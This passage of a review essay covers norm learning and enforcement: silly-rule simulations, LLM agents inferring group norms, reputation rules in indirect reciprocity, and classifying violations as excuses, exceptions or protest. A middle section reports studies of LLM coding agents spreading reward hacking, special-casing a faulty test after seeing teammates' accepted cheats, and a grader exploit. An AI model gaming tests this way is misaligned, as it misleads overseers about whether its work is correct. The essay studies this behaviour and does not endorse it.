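α / (α + β),

where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers it has seen, plus starting values that express its prior belief. Suppose that some upheaval has left it unsure, with starting values of 1.2 and 0.8. If its first important interaction involves a non-punisher, its estimate drops to 1.2 / 3.0, or 40%, and it might leave a group that is actually worth staying in. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, it will see about ten bystanders for each important interaction. If six of them are punishers, its estimate will be 7.2 / 12, or 60%, and it will have risked very little to find out.

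Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents under each condition. In one condition, members had lost confidence that others would punish violations, but 60% were still punishers. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for the 250 time steps reported, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which benefited their members because they would have lost points by staying.

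These benefits disappear if silly rules lower payoffs too much. Punishers in the model give up a small part of their payoff in every interaction to show that they would punish. When members already had a good estimate of the share of punishers, they learned nothing new from silly rules, and groups with many of these rules shrank and collapsed more often as this loss grew.

The argument also assumes that punishers enforce every rule, which may not be true in real groups. If people mock odd arrows but ignore theft, an observer learns little about the important rule from seeing the silly one enforced. The observer would first have to check whether the same people tend to enforce both.

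Even if the assumption holds, an observer should keep track of which rules are important and which are silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary between groups for no reason, while important rules should vary only for a reason, so a newcomer should expect to relearn dress codes more often than speeding rules. An agent that can't follow every rule at once should also give up the silly ones first, but it won't know to do this if it has learned only that people punish violations of both.

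### Learning to punish

Agents in that model already knew what to punish and how. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) examines whether silly rules also help agents that have to learn both from scratch.

Their agents collected 24 kinds of berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work, and then every berry was worth only 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to tell which one had caused the harm. Groups played under no rule, under a taboo on the poisonous berry, or under that taboo plus a second one on a harmless berry.

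When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the other agents saw it change colour. If one of them zapped it, the punisher gained a net 15 points and the offender lost 35, so the group lost 20. If an agent zapped an innocent one, the punisher lost 20 points and the victim lost 35, so the group lost 55.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, agents first got better at punishing offenders and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries, because they had little reason to comply until others punished reliably. Groups with two taboos broke them more often at first, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. These groups then learned more quickly to comply, ate fewer forbidden berries later in training and spent less time poisoned. Some groups with only the poison taboo went back to zapping innocent agents, but none of the groups with two taboos did.

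Groups that avoided the poison more often weren't always better off, because enforcing a pointless taboo also reduced their reward. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one taboo, but only in the middle of training (the third and fourth of ten stretches, after correcting for the number of comparisons). The advantage tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berries or the poison acted more slowly, though not consistently. A silly rule seems most useful when agents have a hard problem to learn and still need practice at punishing.

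In the study by Köster and colleagues, the environment correctly marked every offender and rewarded agents for zapping those it had marked. An agent could learn from being punished that a berry was forbidden, but to punish offenders it only had to learn to recognise the mark. The study therefore did not test whether agents can judge compliance.

### A newcomer shut out of a debate

In the exam-question debates of Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer had to work out a hidden norm from the messages of two established agents, who answered any message that broke the norm with "No response." The newcomer usually ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the established agents ran on GPT-5 Nano. Some of the 48 norms were ordinary instructions, such as including a smiley face or writing exactly three paragraphs, and others used invented words, such as beginning every message with "gramblix".

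The newcomer faced 50 questions, each debated over three rounds. It mostly watched at first and participated more over time. Learning the norm was worth the effort, because the newcomer answered more questions correctly when it could see the others' reasoning. But a newcomer with only a memory of past debates rarely got that benefit, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%.

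Wynn and colleagues tried four designs for the module that edited the newcomer's messages.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the style of past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes the norm is and how it enforces it, then edits |
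| Contrastive | Compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met a refusal, then edits |

All four modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable and followed the norm in about 61% of cases, even though it doesn't infer what the group is punishing. Infer + Edit followed the norm in 63% of cases when it ran on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but only 12% on GPT-5 Nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. The modules were far better at inserting a symbol than at using a word an exact number of times. Some differences had little to do with difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but began them with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because the paper gives two averages (79% and 55%) for the norm of including a check mark.

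The next experiment tested whether the modules could distinguish a norm from a habit. Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents harmless quirks, such as writing in lower case, that the group did not enforce. The modules had the evidence to rule these out, since an agent without a particular quirk still took part in the debate. They copied the quirks anyway, and the modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy quirks the most. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm of including a lightning symbol, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two modules that took sanctions into account, Theory of Mind and Contrastive, copied quirks somewhat less than the others.

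Finally, Wynn and colleagues made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood the norm could have dropped the sonnet and kept the symbol, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

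Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they do so selectively. Wynn and colleagues cite Keupp and colleagues (2016), who found in *Rational over-imitation* that preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. The comparison is suggestive, but children have not been tested in these debates, and a model may fail under a word limit because it is bad at shortening text. Direct Edit was also instructed to match the patterns in past conversations, so it was following instructions when it copied the quirks. The failures of the other three modules are better evidence because those modules were asked for the norm.

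Every test of the modules used the same small newcomer model and the same exam questions, so a stronger newcomer might do better, although the larger models inside the modules did not solve the problem. The results show that an agent can follow a norm without knowing which part of its behaviour the group cares about. Such an agent would be a poor monitor because it might report others for leaving out the star.

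### When the group accepts a violation

If punishment is evidence that an act is forbidden, visible acceptance should be evidence that it is allowed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when that acceptance contradicts a rule every agent has read. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In many experiments the agents could read a shared record of their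 teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected".

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat later cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Import AI (2026) describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems.

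Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. Several comparisons, drawn from different experiments with the same model, help to test this.

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
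| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row supports Vaid's explanation. These agents had no example to copy, yet one sentence about acceptance made them about seven times as likely to cheat. Some agents also gave acceptance as their reason. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

Permission can't explain the last two rows, because the group had visibly disapproved of the cheat. Vaid's other explanation is that agents learn from a teammate's working code in the record how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution fails. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where submissions had no labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Acceptance therefore seems to make copying more likely, but agents often copy without it.

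The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the further possibility that, in similar cases, agents adopt a peer's exploit because it helps justify what they were already doing. This fits Vaid's results less well because so few agents cheated on their own, though the effect of a single sentence suggests that many needed little encouragement.

"Permission" is also ambiguous here. An agent might conclude that the rule doesn't cover the act, or that the act is forbidden but nobody will punish it. Vaid measured whether agents cheated but didn't ask them whether their teammate had broken the rule, so the behaviour fits either reading. A test on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, measured internal activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents scored 0.49 after seeing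 an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label itself registered as permission.

Hadfield and Weingast's theory makes the distinction less important. If a group reliably accepts an act, the act isn't punishable in that group, regardless of the instructions. An agent that copied an accepted cheat may have correctly judged what its group allows, and a monitor that learned from the same record would classify the cheat as compliance.

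Criticism from teammates worked best when it came early. When agents saw the unlabelled code of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message in which an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. With such a message, agents don't have to work out which act was wrong. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. A warning placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

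Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance, which means keeping to a community's classifications even when a violation is unlikely to bring a sanction. Claude's behaviour looks like compliance if the instructions, rather than the automatic check, set the norm.

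## Judging an act by the standing of the person it affects

A sanction is evidence about the act that provoked it, but observers also have to judge the sanction itself. In the simulations of Köster and colleagues, agents could tell a deserved zap from an undeserved one only because offenders changed colour. Real offenders are rarely marked this way, so an observer who missed the offence may mistake a punishment for an attack.

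Biologists have studied this problem in a simple form, where the only way to punish people is to refuse to help them. Whether a refusal breaks a norm of cooperation depends on the standing of the person who needs help. It breaks the norm if that person is in good standing, but may enforce it if they have a record of refusing others.

### Reputation in the donation game

In the donation game, two members of a large group meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If help costs 1 and is worth 5, everyone does better in a group where all donors help than in one where none do, but each donor saves 1 by refusing. The two may never meet again, so the recipient may have no chance to return the favour or retaliate.

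Indirect reciprocity is a way out of this dilemma. Other members watch and judge the donor, and later donors help only recipients with a good reputation. Helping then benefits the donor because it brings help from third parties. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studied agents that learn when to help. Under suitable rules, cooperation was stable if agents could nearly always see each other's reputations and valued each future round at more than c/b of the present one, which is 20% in the example.

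After seeing a donor help or refuse to help a recipient, an observer uses an assessment rule to mark the donor as good or bad. The simplest rule, scoring, gives donors a good mark for helping and a bad mark for refusing. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) explain in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that scoring is flawed because it spreads bad reputations. A donor who refuses to help a bad recipient gets a bad mark, even from observers who would have done the same, and anyone who then refuses to help that donor gets a bad mark too.

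### Four assessment rules

An observer can avoid this by considering the recipient's standing. The table shows the mark a donor gets under scoring and under three rules that consider it.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
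| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only when the recipient is bad. Under simple standing, the donor then gets a good mark whether they help or refuse. Under stern judging, they get a good mark only if they refuse, and under shunning they get a bad mark either way. Only simple standing and stern judging therefore treat a refusal as justified, based solely on the recipient's reputation and not on the donor's reasons.

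Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a wider set of rules, in which the mark can also depend on the donor's previous standing. They found eight, known as the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinion of each member. Of these, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's previous standing.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared the four rules in a simulated group of 100 with shared reputations. Members could always help, never help or help only recipients with good reputations, and they tended to copy whichever strategy brought the largest gains. When recipients gained five times what helpers gave up and error rates were 1%, cooperation averaged 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under scoring and 24% under shunning.

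### When observers disagree

These results assume that observers never disagree about anyone. Suppose instead that Ben refuses to help Ann, who is in good standing, and that Cara sees this but Dev does not. Cara later refuses to help Ben. Dev still thinks well of Ben, so he sees Cara's refusal as selfish and marks her as bad. When Dev then refuses to help Cara, everyone who saw Ben's offence marks Dev as bad. Cara and Dev both followed the rule correctly given what they knew, but each is now in bad standing with at least one observer.

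The punisher can also be mistaken. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which a donor sometimes refused to help a generous recipient whom the donor wrongly thought bad. The other observers knew the recipient was good and collectively turned against the donor. To tell this donor from Cara, an observer would have to know what the recipient had really done.

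A simplified calculation shows how far such disagreements spread under stern judging. Let q be the probability that two observers agree about the recipient. Whatever the donor does, the correct mark for a good recipient is the opposite of the correct mark for a bad one. Observers who agree about the recipient should therefore agree about the donor, and observers who disagree should give the donor opposite marks. But each observer independently gives the wrong mark with probability e. The probability that both are right or both are wrong is

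a = (1 − e)² + e².

In that case, they agree about the donor if they agreed about the recipient, and disagree if they didn't. If only one of them errs, agreement turns into disagreement and disagreement into agreement. The probability that they agree about the donor is therefore

q′ = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

For any e strictly between 0 and 1, the only value of q that stays the same from one round to the next is 1/2. Rearranging the formula gives the speed at which agreement approaches that value:

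q′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)² × (q − 1/2).

Suppose observers begin in full agreement and err 5% of the time. After a round in which every member has been a donor once, two observers agree on about 90.5% of members. After ten rounds, they agree on about 56%. With an error rate of 1%, agreement takes about 17 rounds to fall to 75%, so greater accuracy slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

When average agreement is 1/2, observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and reputations are worthless. If a share p of a large group thinks someone is good, two random observers agree about that person with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is never less than 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when p does. Average agreement can therefore fall to 1/2 only if half of the group thinks each member is good. This is true however donors behave, so people who always help would have no better reputations than people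 who never do.

Published analyses reach the same result with fewer simplifications. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) works out the full distribution of opinions. Under stern judging, about half of the group thinks well of each member, and the error rates don't affect where opinions settle.

Uchida and Sasaki also let observers miss some games, and found that this brings the share of good opinions down to 1/2 even if nobody misjudges what they see. The simplified calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes that both observers see every act, so with e = 0 agreement stays where it began. An observer who misses an act keeps an outdated opinion of the donor, and can then disagree with one who saw it.

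In one of their simulations, 99% of a group of 100 saw each game, and observers misjudged 1% of what they saw. Opinions largely matched after 50 games but were in disorder after 5,000, or about 50 per donor. Agreement at that point is about 57% by the simplified calculation, which ignores the missed games.

Failing to judge some acts does much less harm if the group shares its verdicts. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that, in this case, it has no effect on cooperation or on which rules are stable. If the group judges only half of all acts, each verdict lasts twice as long on average, and these higher stakes offset the lower chance of being judged.

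### How helping repairs disagreement

Under simple standing, a donor who helps gets a good mark whatever the recipient's reputation. Two observers who disagree about the recipient can therefore still agree about the donor. Suppose donors help 90% of the time, whether or not the observers agree about the recipient, and observers err 5% of the time. The observers' long-run rate of agreement is then about 90%, compared with 50% under stern judging.

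Refusals remain a problem. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas imply that, with a 1% error rate, about 1% of members have just refused someone nearly everyone thinks is good, and another 1% have just refused someone nearly everyone thinks is bad. Most observers judge the first group bad and the second good, as the rule requires. But if donors always act as they intend, nobody in this model refuses out of selfishness, so the members with a bad reputation got it by trying to enforce the norm against the wrong person.

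### Which rules survive private opinions

An assessment rule can last only if its users do at least as well as people who ignore it. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 rules that depend only on the act and the recipient's standing for evolutionary stability, meaning that once everyone uses a rule, a few newcomers using any of the other 15 cannot do better. Only simple standing, shunning and a rule that marks everyone as bad can be stable when observers judge privately and make mistakes.

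| Rule | Share of donors who help when everyone uses the rule and errors are rare | Can it be stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | About 1/2 | No |
| Simple standing | About 1 − 2e | Yes, if b/c is neither too low nor too high |
| Shunning | About e, where stable | Yes, but in a narrow range |
| Stern judging | About 1/2 | Never |

Stern judging fails because it gives people no reason to help. Its users help half the time and receive help half the time, so they earn (b − c)/2 per game on average. Someone who never helps has the same reputation and earns b/2.

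With a 10% error rate, simple standing was stable when the recipient gained three times what the donor gave up, but not when the ratio was 1.1 or 20. This result depends on which newcomers are tested. The most lenient ones in that test marked everyone as good but, like everyone else, made mistakes and so occasionally refused to help. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) tests newcomers who always intend to help. If errors of judgement are rare and donors always act as they intend, simple standing is stable against these newcomers only when the recipient gains less than twice what the donor gives up.

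Simple arithmetic explains the limit. A user of simple standing gives and receives help about 1 − 2e of the time. An unconditional helper always pays c, but only a share e of donors wrongly refuse to help in return. The helper's advantage is

[(1 − e)b − c] − (1 − 2e)(b − c) = e(b − 2c),

which is positive when b is more than twice c. Unconditional helpers might seem harmless, but they never punish anyone. Once they have become common, people who never help can live off them.

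An observer could detect unconditional helpers by marking donors as bad when they help bad recipients, as under stern judging. But observers who disagree about the recipient will then also disagree about the donor. Two of the leading eight rules compromise by marking a good donor as bad for helping a bad recipient, but a bad donor as good for doing the same, which eventually stops the disagreement from spreading. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that these two rules resist unconditional helpers better than simple standing does, but that under them only about 80% of donors help, even when errors of judgement are rare.

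Hilbe and colleagues' results were less encouraging. In their simulations, 50 players could follow one of the leading eight rules, always help or never help, and they tended to imitate whoever earned more. Recipients gained five times what donors gave up, each observer misperceived 5% of acts, and players other than the donor and recipient saw 90% of games. The population used simple standing only 0.5% of the time and stern judging almost never. It used consistent standing, one of the two compromise rules, 89% of the time, but even then the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

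The results for simple standing can be reconciled because the researchers asked different questions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether an established rule can keep out a few newcomers in a very large population. Hilbe and colleagues asked how often a small population uses the rule over the long run, when chance can also help newcomers take over. They also set the benefit at five times the cost, well above the limit of two. Once everyone had stopped helping, simple standing had less than one chance in a thousand of spreading from a single user to the whole group. The rule may therefore work well in a group that already cooperates but poorly in one that has to start from nothing.

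### Observers who differ in accuracy

The studies so far give every observer the same error rate. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) gives each of 100 simulated people their own rate, from 0% to 50%, which is equivalent to guessing. Under simple standing, a person with error rate σ thinks about (3 − 2σ)/4 of the others are good. This is 75% for a perfect observer and 50% for a guesser, so error-prone people refuse help more often.

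Carelessness lowered observers' own payoffs most clearly under Judging, another of the leading eight. Judging differs from stern judging only in giving a bad mark, instead of a good one, to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Under this rule, accurate observers come to see almost everyone as bad. Careless observers wrongly see more people as good and give up some of their payoff to help them, but receive little more help in return.

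Le and Baek suggest that this makes Judging the best protected of the eight rules against errors of assessment. But careful observers do better under it mainly by refusing to help, so it is of little use to a group that wants cooperation. The finding still shows that a rule can reward accurate judgement without rewarding good conduct.

### The rules that language models apply

Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to mark donors as good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios with different names and situations. Nearly all the models marked donors good for helping good recipients and bad for refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but disagreed with one another about refusals, which put them between scoring and simple standing. The gender and cultural background that the names suggested also influenced nearly all the models to some degree.

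Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. In the simulated group, its verdicts produced the most cooperation of any model when everyone shared them, and almost none when members judged privately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but that cooperation held up much better when members judged privately. When the researchers told models to maximise cooperation, those tested moved towards scoring, which made them more likely to treat a justified refusal as an offence. All 21 models are now old, and newer ones may judge differently.

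### Public records, gossip and leniency

The most direct way to keep observers from disagreeing is to use a public record. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), one randomly chosen member of each group observes the donor and announces a verdict that everyone adopts. Because they cannot then disagree, a rule as strict as stern judging becomes workable.

A mistake on a public record affects everyone's opinion. If observers err 2% of the time and judge privately, a donor who deserves a good mark loses the goodwill of about 2% of them, whereas a single announced verdict with the same error rate gives the donor a 2% chance of losing everyone's. The donor can recover by helping a recipient in good standing, but until then can expect no help from anyone who follows the record. Whoever keeps the record also needs a reason to report honestly.

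Gossip lets observers compare opinions without a central record. Suppose that, after each act, two observers talk and settle on a single verdict with probability g. The calculation for stern judging becomes

q′ = g + (1 − g) × [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)].

With a 5% error rate, agreement settles at about 68% if members gossip after one act in ten, and at 92% if they gossip after every second act. Gossip therefore has to be frequent for a strict rule to work. It also makes opinions more alike without necessarily making them more accurate, and a false rumour that reaches only some members creates new disagreements.

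*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested gossip among ten learning agents that gathered apples and could use a beam to remove each other from play temporarily. Observers thought worse of an agent that fired at a target in good standing, but not if the target was in bad standing. Each agent either formed its opinions alone or averaged them with those of nearby agents or the whole group.

Agents with reputations gathered over 110 apples each on average, while agents without them gathered about 50. When opinions reached the whole group, agents aimed more of their shots at targets in bad standing and left more apples to regrow, but the harvest was shared less equally. Wu suggests that everyone targeted an agent in bad standing, which left it little chance to restore its reputation. Sharing opinions only with neighbours avoided most of this inequality and kept most of the benefits.

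However, the experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is that observers can disagree about the target's standing. Every observer used the target's average reputation across the group to decide whether a shot was aggression, so they could not disagree about that standing even when they did not gossip. Wu also measured the accuracy of punishment against this average, which shows whether agents punished unpopular targets but not whether those targets had done anything wrong. Agents always gossiped truthfully and received a direct reward for having a good reputation.

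A more lenient rule requires neither a record nor gossip. Simple standing already repairs many disagreements, but it is also lenient towards people who never help. Hilbe and colleagues found that when such people made up a third of a group, users of simple standing thought well of 31% of them on average, because they earned a good mark for refusing to help another bad member.

Observers can also forgive at random, as in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. If they forgive when marking donors, two observers will often forgive different people and so disagree more about who is good. Donors can instead forgive by occasionally helping a bad recipient. Under simple standing, this doesn't add to the disagreement, because helping always earns a good mark, but these donors also help people who exploit them.

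*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded opinions. If Dev rated Cara on a scale, one misunderstood refusal would lower her score without canceling everything he had seen her do before. The drawback is that a donor who stopped helping after years of generosity would keep a good reputation for some time.

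## Separating violations from exceptions, excuses and protest

In the donation game, an observer can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one by the recipient's reputation alone. For most norms, reputation isn't enough. Suppose a social media platform bans explicit images, including images of female nipples, and its automated moderator detects one. The post breaks the rule, but the person who posted it may not have known the rule, may have been teaching others to check for breast cancer, or may have wanted to be banned as a protest against the rule. The platform has good reason to treat these people differently, although the moderator detects the same image each time.

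### Five kinds of violation

Slavkovik and colleagues, whose procedure waives the fine for a taxi that speeds in a medical emergency, first sort violations by intention. A violation is unintentional if the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. They call intentional violations disobedience and distinguish four types. An agent can also depart from an order without deciding to disobey, as when a robot breaks down. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing this with true disobedience.

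*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives an example of a justified exception. A blind person tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. Activists who defy a ban on certain images are an example of civil disobedience. They keep posting the forbidden images, and keep losing their accounts, because they think the ban hinders breast self-examination videos and makes breastfeeding seem shameful.

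| Type | Example | Wants others to see it? | Accepts the sanction? | Argument offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | A user who has never heard of the image ban | Indifferent | No | Excuse | Usually a milder sanction, and clearer rules |
| Direct disobedience | A taxi that speeds to save time | No | No | None that justifies it | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
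| Justified exception | The guide dog | Indifferent | No, expects a waiver | Justification | Waiver, with the breach on record |
| Civil disobedience | The activists | Yes | Yes | Explanation of why the rule should change | Sanction, and a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car that always speeds because its owner wants to show off their wealth | Yes | Yes, it is the point | None | Sanction, and a review of the penalties |

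The guide dog and the activists both have respectable reasons for disobeying, but the activists want the rule changed, while the dog's user still wants the dog to obey commands in future. If the platform treated the activists' posts as exceptions, it would lift their bans but leave the rule unchanged. If it treated them as ordinary violations, it would miss a sign that the rule was doing harm.

### Justifications, excuses and explanations

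Slavkovik and colleagues define a justification as the reasons why an agent should not be sanctioned for an intentional violation. An excuse shows that the agent could not help breaking the norm. An explanation clarifies how the violation came about. They consider "explanation" the right term for what a protester offers, since a protester could have obeyed and doesn't ask for a waiver.

Boella, Broersen and colleagues (2009) distinguish five kinds of excuse. The examples below are invented and all concern the image ban.

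| Kind of excuse | What the agent claims | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | It lacked knowledge | "I didn't know about the ban" | Whether the platform had shown the user the rule |
| Power-based | It was unable to comply | "My account posted it automatically and I couldn't stop it" | The account's logs |
| Norm-based | Another norm took priority | "My clinic requires me to publish this" | The clinic's rules |
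| Counts-as | The norm's terms do not cover the act | "A medical diagram isn't explicit" | Earlier decisions about diagrams |
| Social | Others do the same | "Everyone posts these" | Whether the platform removes other people's posts |

Boella and colleagues suggest that norm-based excuses preserve other agents' trust better than counts-as excuses do. This may be because an agent that broke one norm to keep another has at least shown that it takes norms seriously.

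However, a norm-based excuse is hard to distinguish from a justification. The guide dog could say that protecting its user took priority over obeying, which fits both definitions. The label matters because a justification can earn a full waiver, while an excuse leads Slavkovik and colleagues' system to record the violation as unintentional. That record would be wrong for the dog, which knew the command and deliberately disobeyed it. It would also be wrong for someone who speeds because a passenger is threatening them, although the philosopher Bernard Gert counts duress as an excuse.

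Gert also proposed testing whether a violation is justified by whether impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow it. If they all would, the violation is strongly justifiable. If they would disagree, it is weakly justifiable, and if none would, it is unjustifiable. "Publicly" means that these agents must be willing to let everyone know that such violations are acceptable. Slavkovik and colleagues judge the guide dog's disobedience strongly justifiable, and the speeding by the impatient taxi and the show-off unjustifiable. The test sets a standard for justification, but a monitor can't consult impartial agents and has to predict what they would allow. Its predictions are most likely to be wrong in weakly justifiable cases, where the agents themselves would disagree.

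### From observation to response

Slavkovik and colleagues' system handles each event as follows:

1. The institution opens a case. It records who did what, when and in what circumstances, along with the evidence (such as logs or witness reports), an account of what happened and any argument from the actor.
2. It works out which norms applied and whether the act broke any of them. If not, it closes the case as compliant.
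3. If information is missing or contradictory, it tries to fill the gap, for example by asking the actor for a reason. If the circumstances turn out to be different, it repeats step 2.
4. It checks the actor's argument. If the argument is a justification that holds up, and enforcement policy allows a waiver for this kind of breach, it waives or reduces the sanction and records an exception.
5. It classifies any remaining breach as one of the other four types.
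6. It sends the case to the response for that type. If new evidence later changes the classification, the change goes on record too.

Step 5, which classifies the violation, needs the most evidence about the actor. A violation counts as unintentional only if the actor has an excuse that holds up when checked. It counts as civil disobedience only if the actor announced it, presented it as an attempt to change the rule, gave an explanation that holds up, and showed willingness to accept the sanction. It counts as trolling only if the actor announced it, gave no reason, showed signs such as boasting or repeated provocation, and treated the sanction as the goal. Every other violation is direct disobedience, including any whose excuse or justification fails the check. Being seen breaking a rule, as when a camera catches a speeding driver, is not enough to make someone a protester or a troll.

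At step 2, the guide dog's disobedience counts as a breach of the norm to obey the user. At step 4, the dog's sensor recording of the car supports its justification, and the case ends there if policy allows waivers for safety. The activists ask for no waiver, so their case goes on to step 5. They lose their accounts, and the people who review the platform's rules receive a record of the protest.

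Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their conceptual proposal, and they argue that a toy system for one narrow domain would have taught them no more about its weaknesses than analysis did. That seems too pessimistic, since even a small trial could show whether two people would classify the same cases the same way. They also assume a single set of norms and an institution that makes no mistakes, so their design has no procedure for appeals. It leaves out whistleblowers, who may break privacy norms to warn the public and sometimes do so anonymously.

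Anonymous protest causes a similar problem. *Disruptive Disobedience*, by Edyvane and Kulenovic, discusses "hacktivists" who disrupt institutions covertly and so don't fit the traditional picture of a protester who acts openly and accepts the penalty. The system would treat them as direct disobedients, and their protest would never reach the people who review the rules.

Even an open protester may not accept the penalty. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) argues that some restrained climate protests, undertaken as a last resort, have as good a claim to vindication as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. The report also outlines how deep conviction could excuse non-violent climate activism. But Slavkovik and colleagues' system allows each breach only one type. A protester who asked for a waiver and didn't get it would probably count as a direct disobedient, while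 one whose conviction the institution accepted as an excuse would count as having broken the law unintentionally.

### When norms conflict

Many exceptions arise because an agent can't follow two norms at once. In an example from Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water. Another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is not close by. Suppose that the hospital requires robots to bring patients what they ask for, and also requires the nearest free robot to help anyone in danger. The robot goes to the patient in danger, and the first patient gets no water. The verdict depends on the hospital's rules and on the facts:

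- If the rules say that emergencies come first, the duty to bring water did not apply, and the robot complied.
- If the rules don't rank the two duties, both applied. The robot breached one of them, and the hospital should waive the sanction.
- If the other patient's robot was in fact already at the bedside, the second duty did not apply, and failing to bring the water was a violation. The robot might be excused if it couldn't have known.
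- If the emergency ended an hour ago and the robot still hasn't brought the water, it needs a new justification.

When the rules don't rank the norms, the agent has to weigh them itself. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues model this by giving each reason two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. In their example, an activist's reasons for open protest give 8 points of support for protesting and 5 points against obeying, while the reasons for obeying give 4 points of support for obeying and 3 points against protesting. Protest is acceptable because the support for it is at least as great as the points against it (8 to 3), and it is required because the points against obeying exceed the support for obeying (5 to 4). If the points against obeying were also 4, the activist would be free to do either. The numbers are made up,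 and a monitor that gave slightly less weight to public health could reach a different conclusion from the same reasons.

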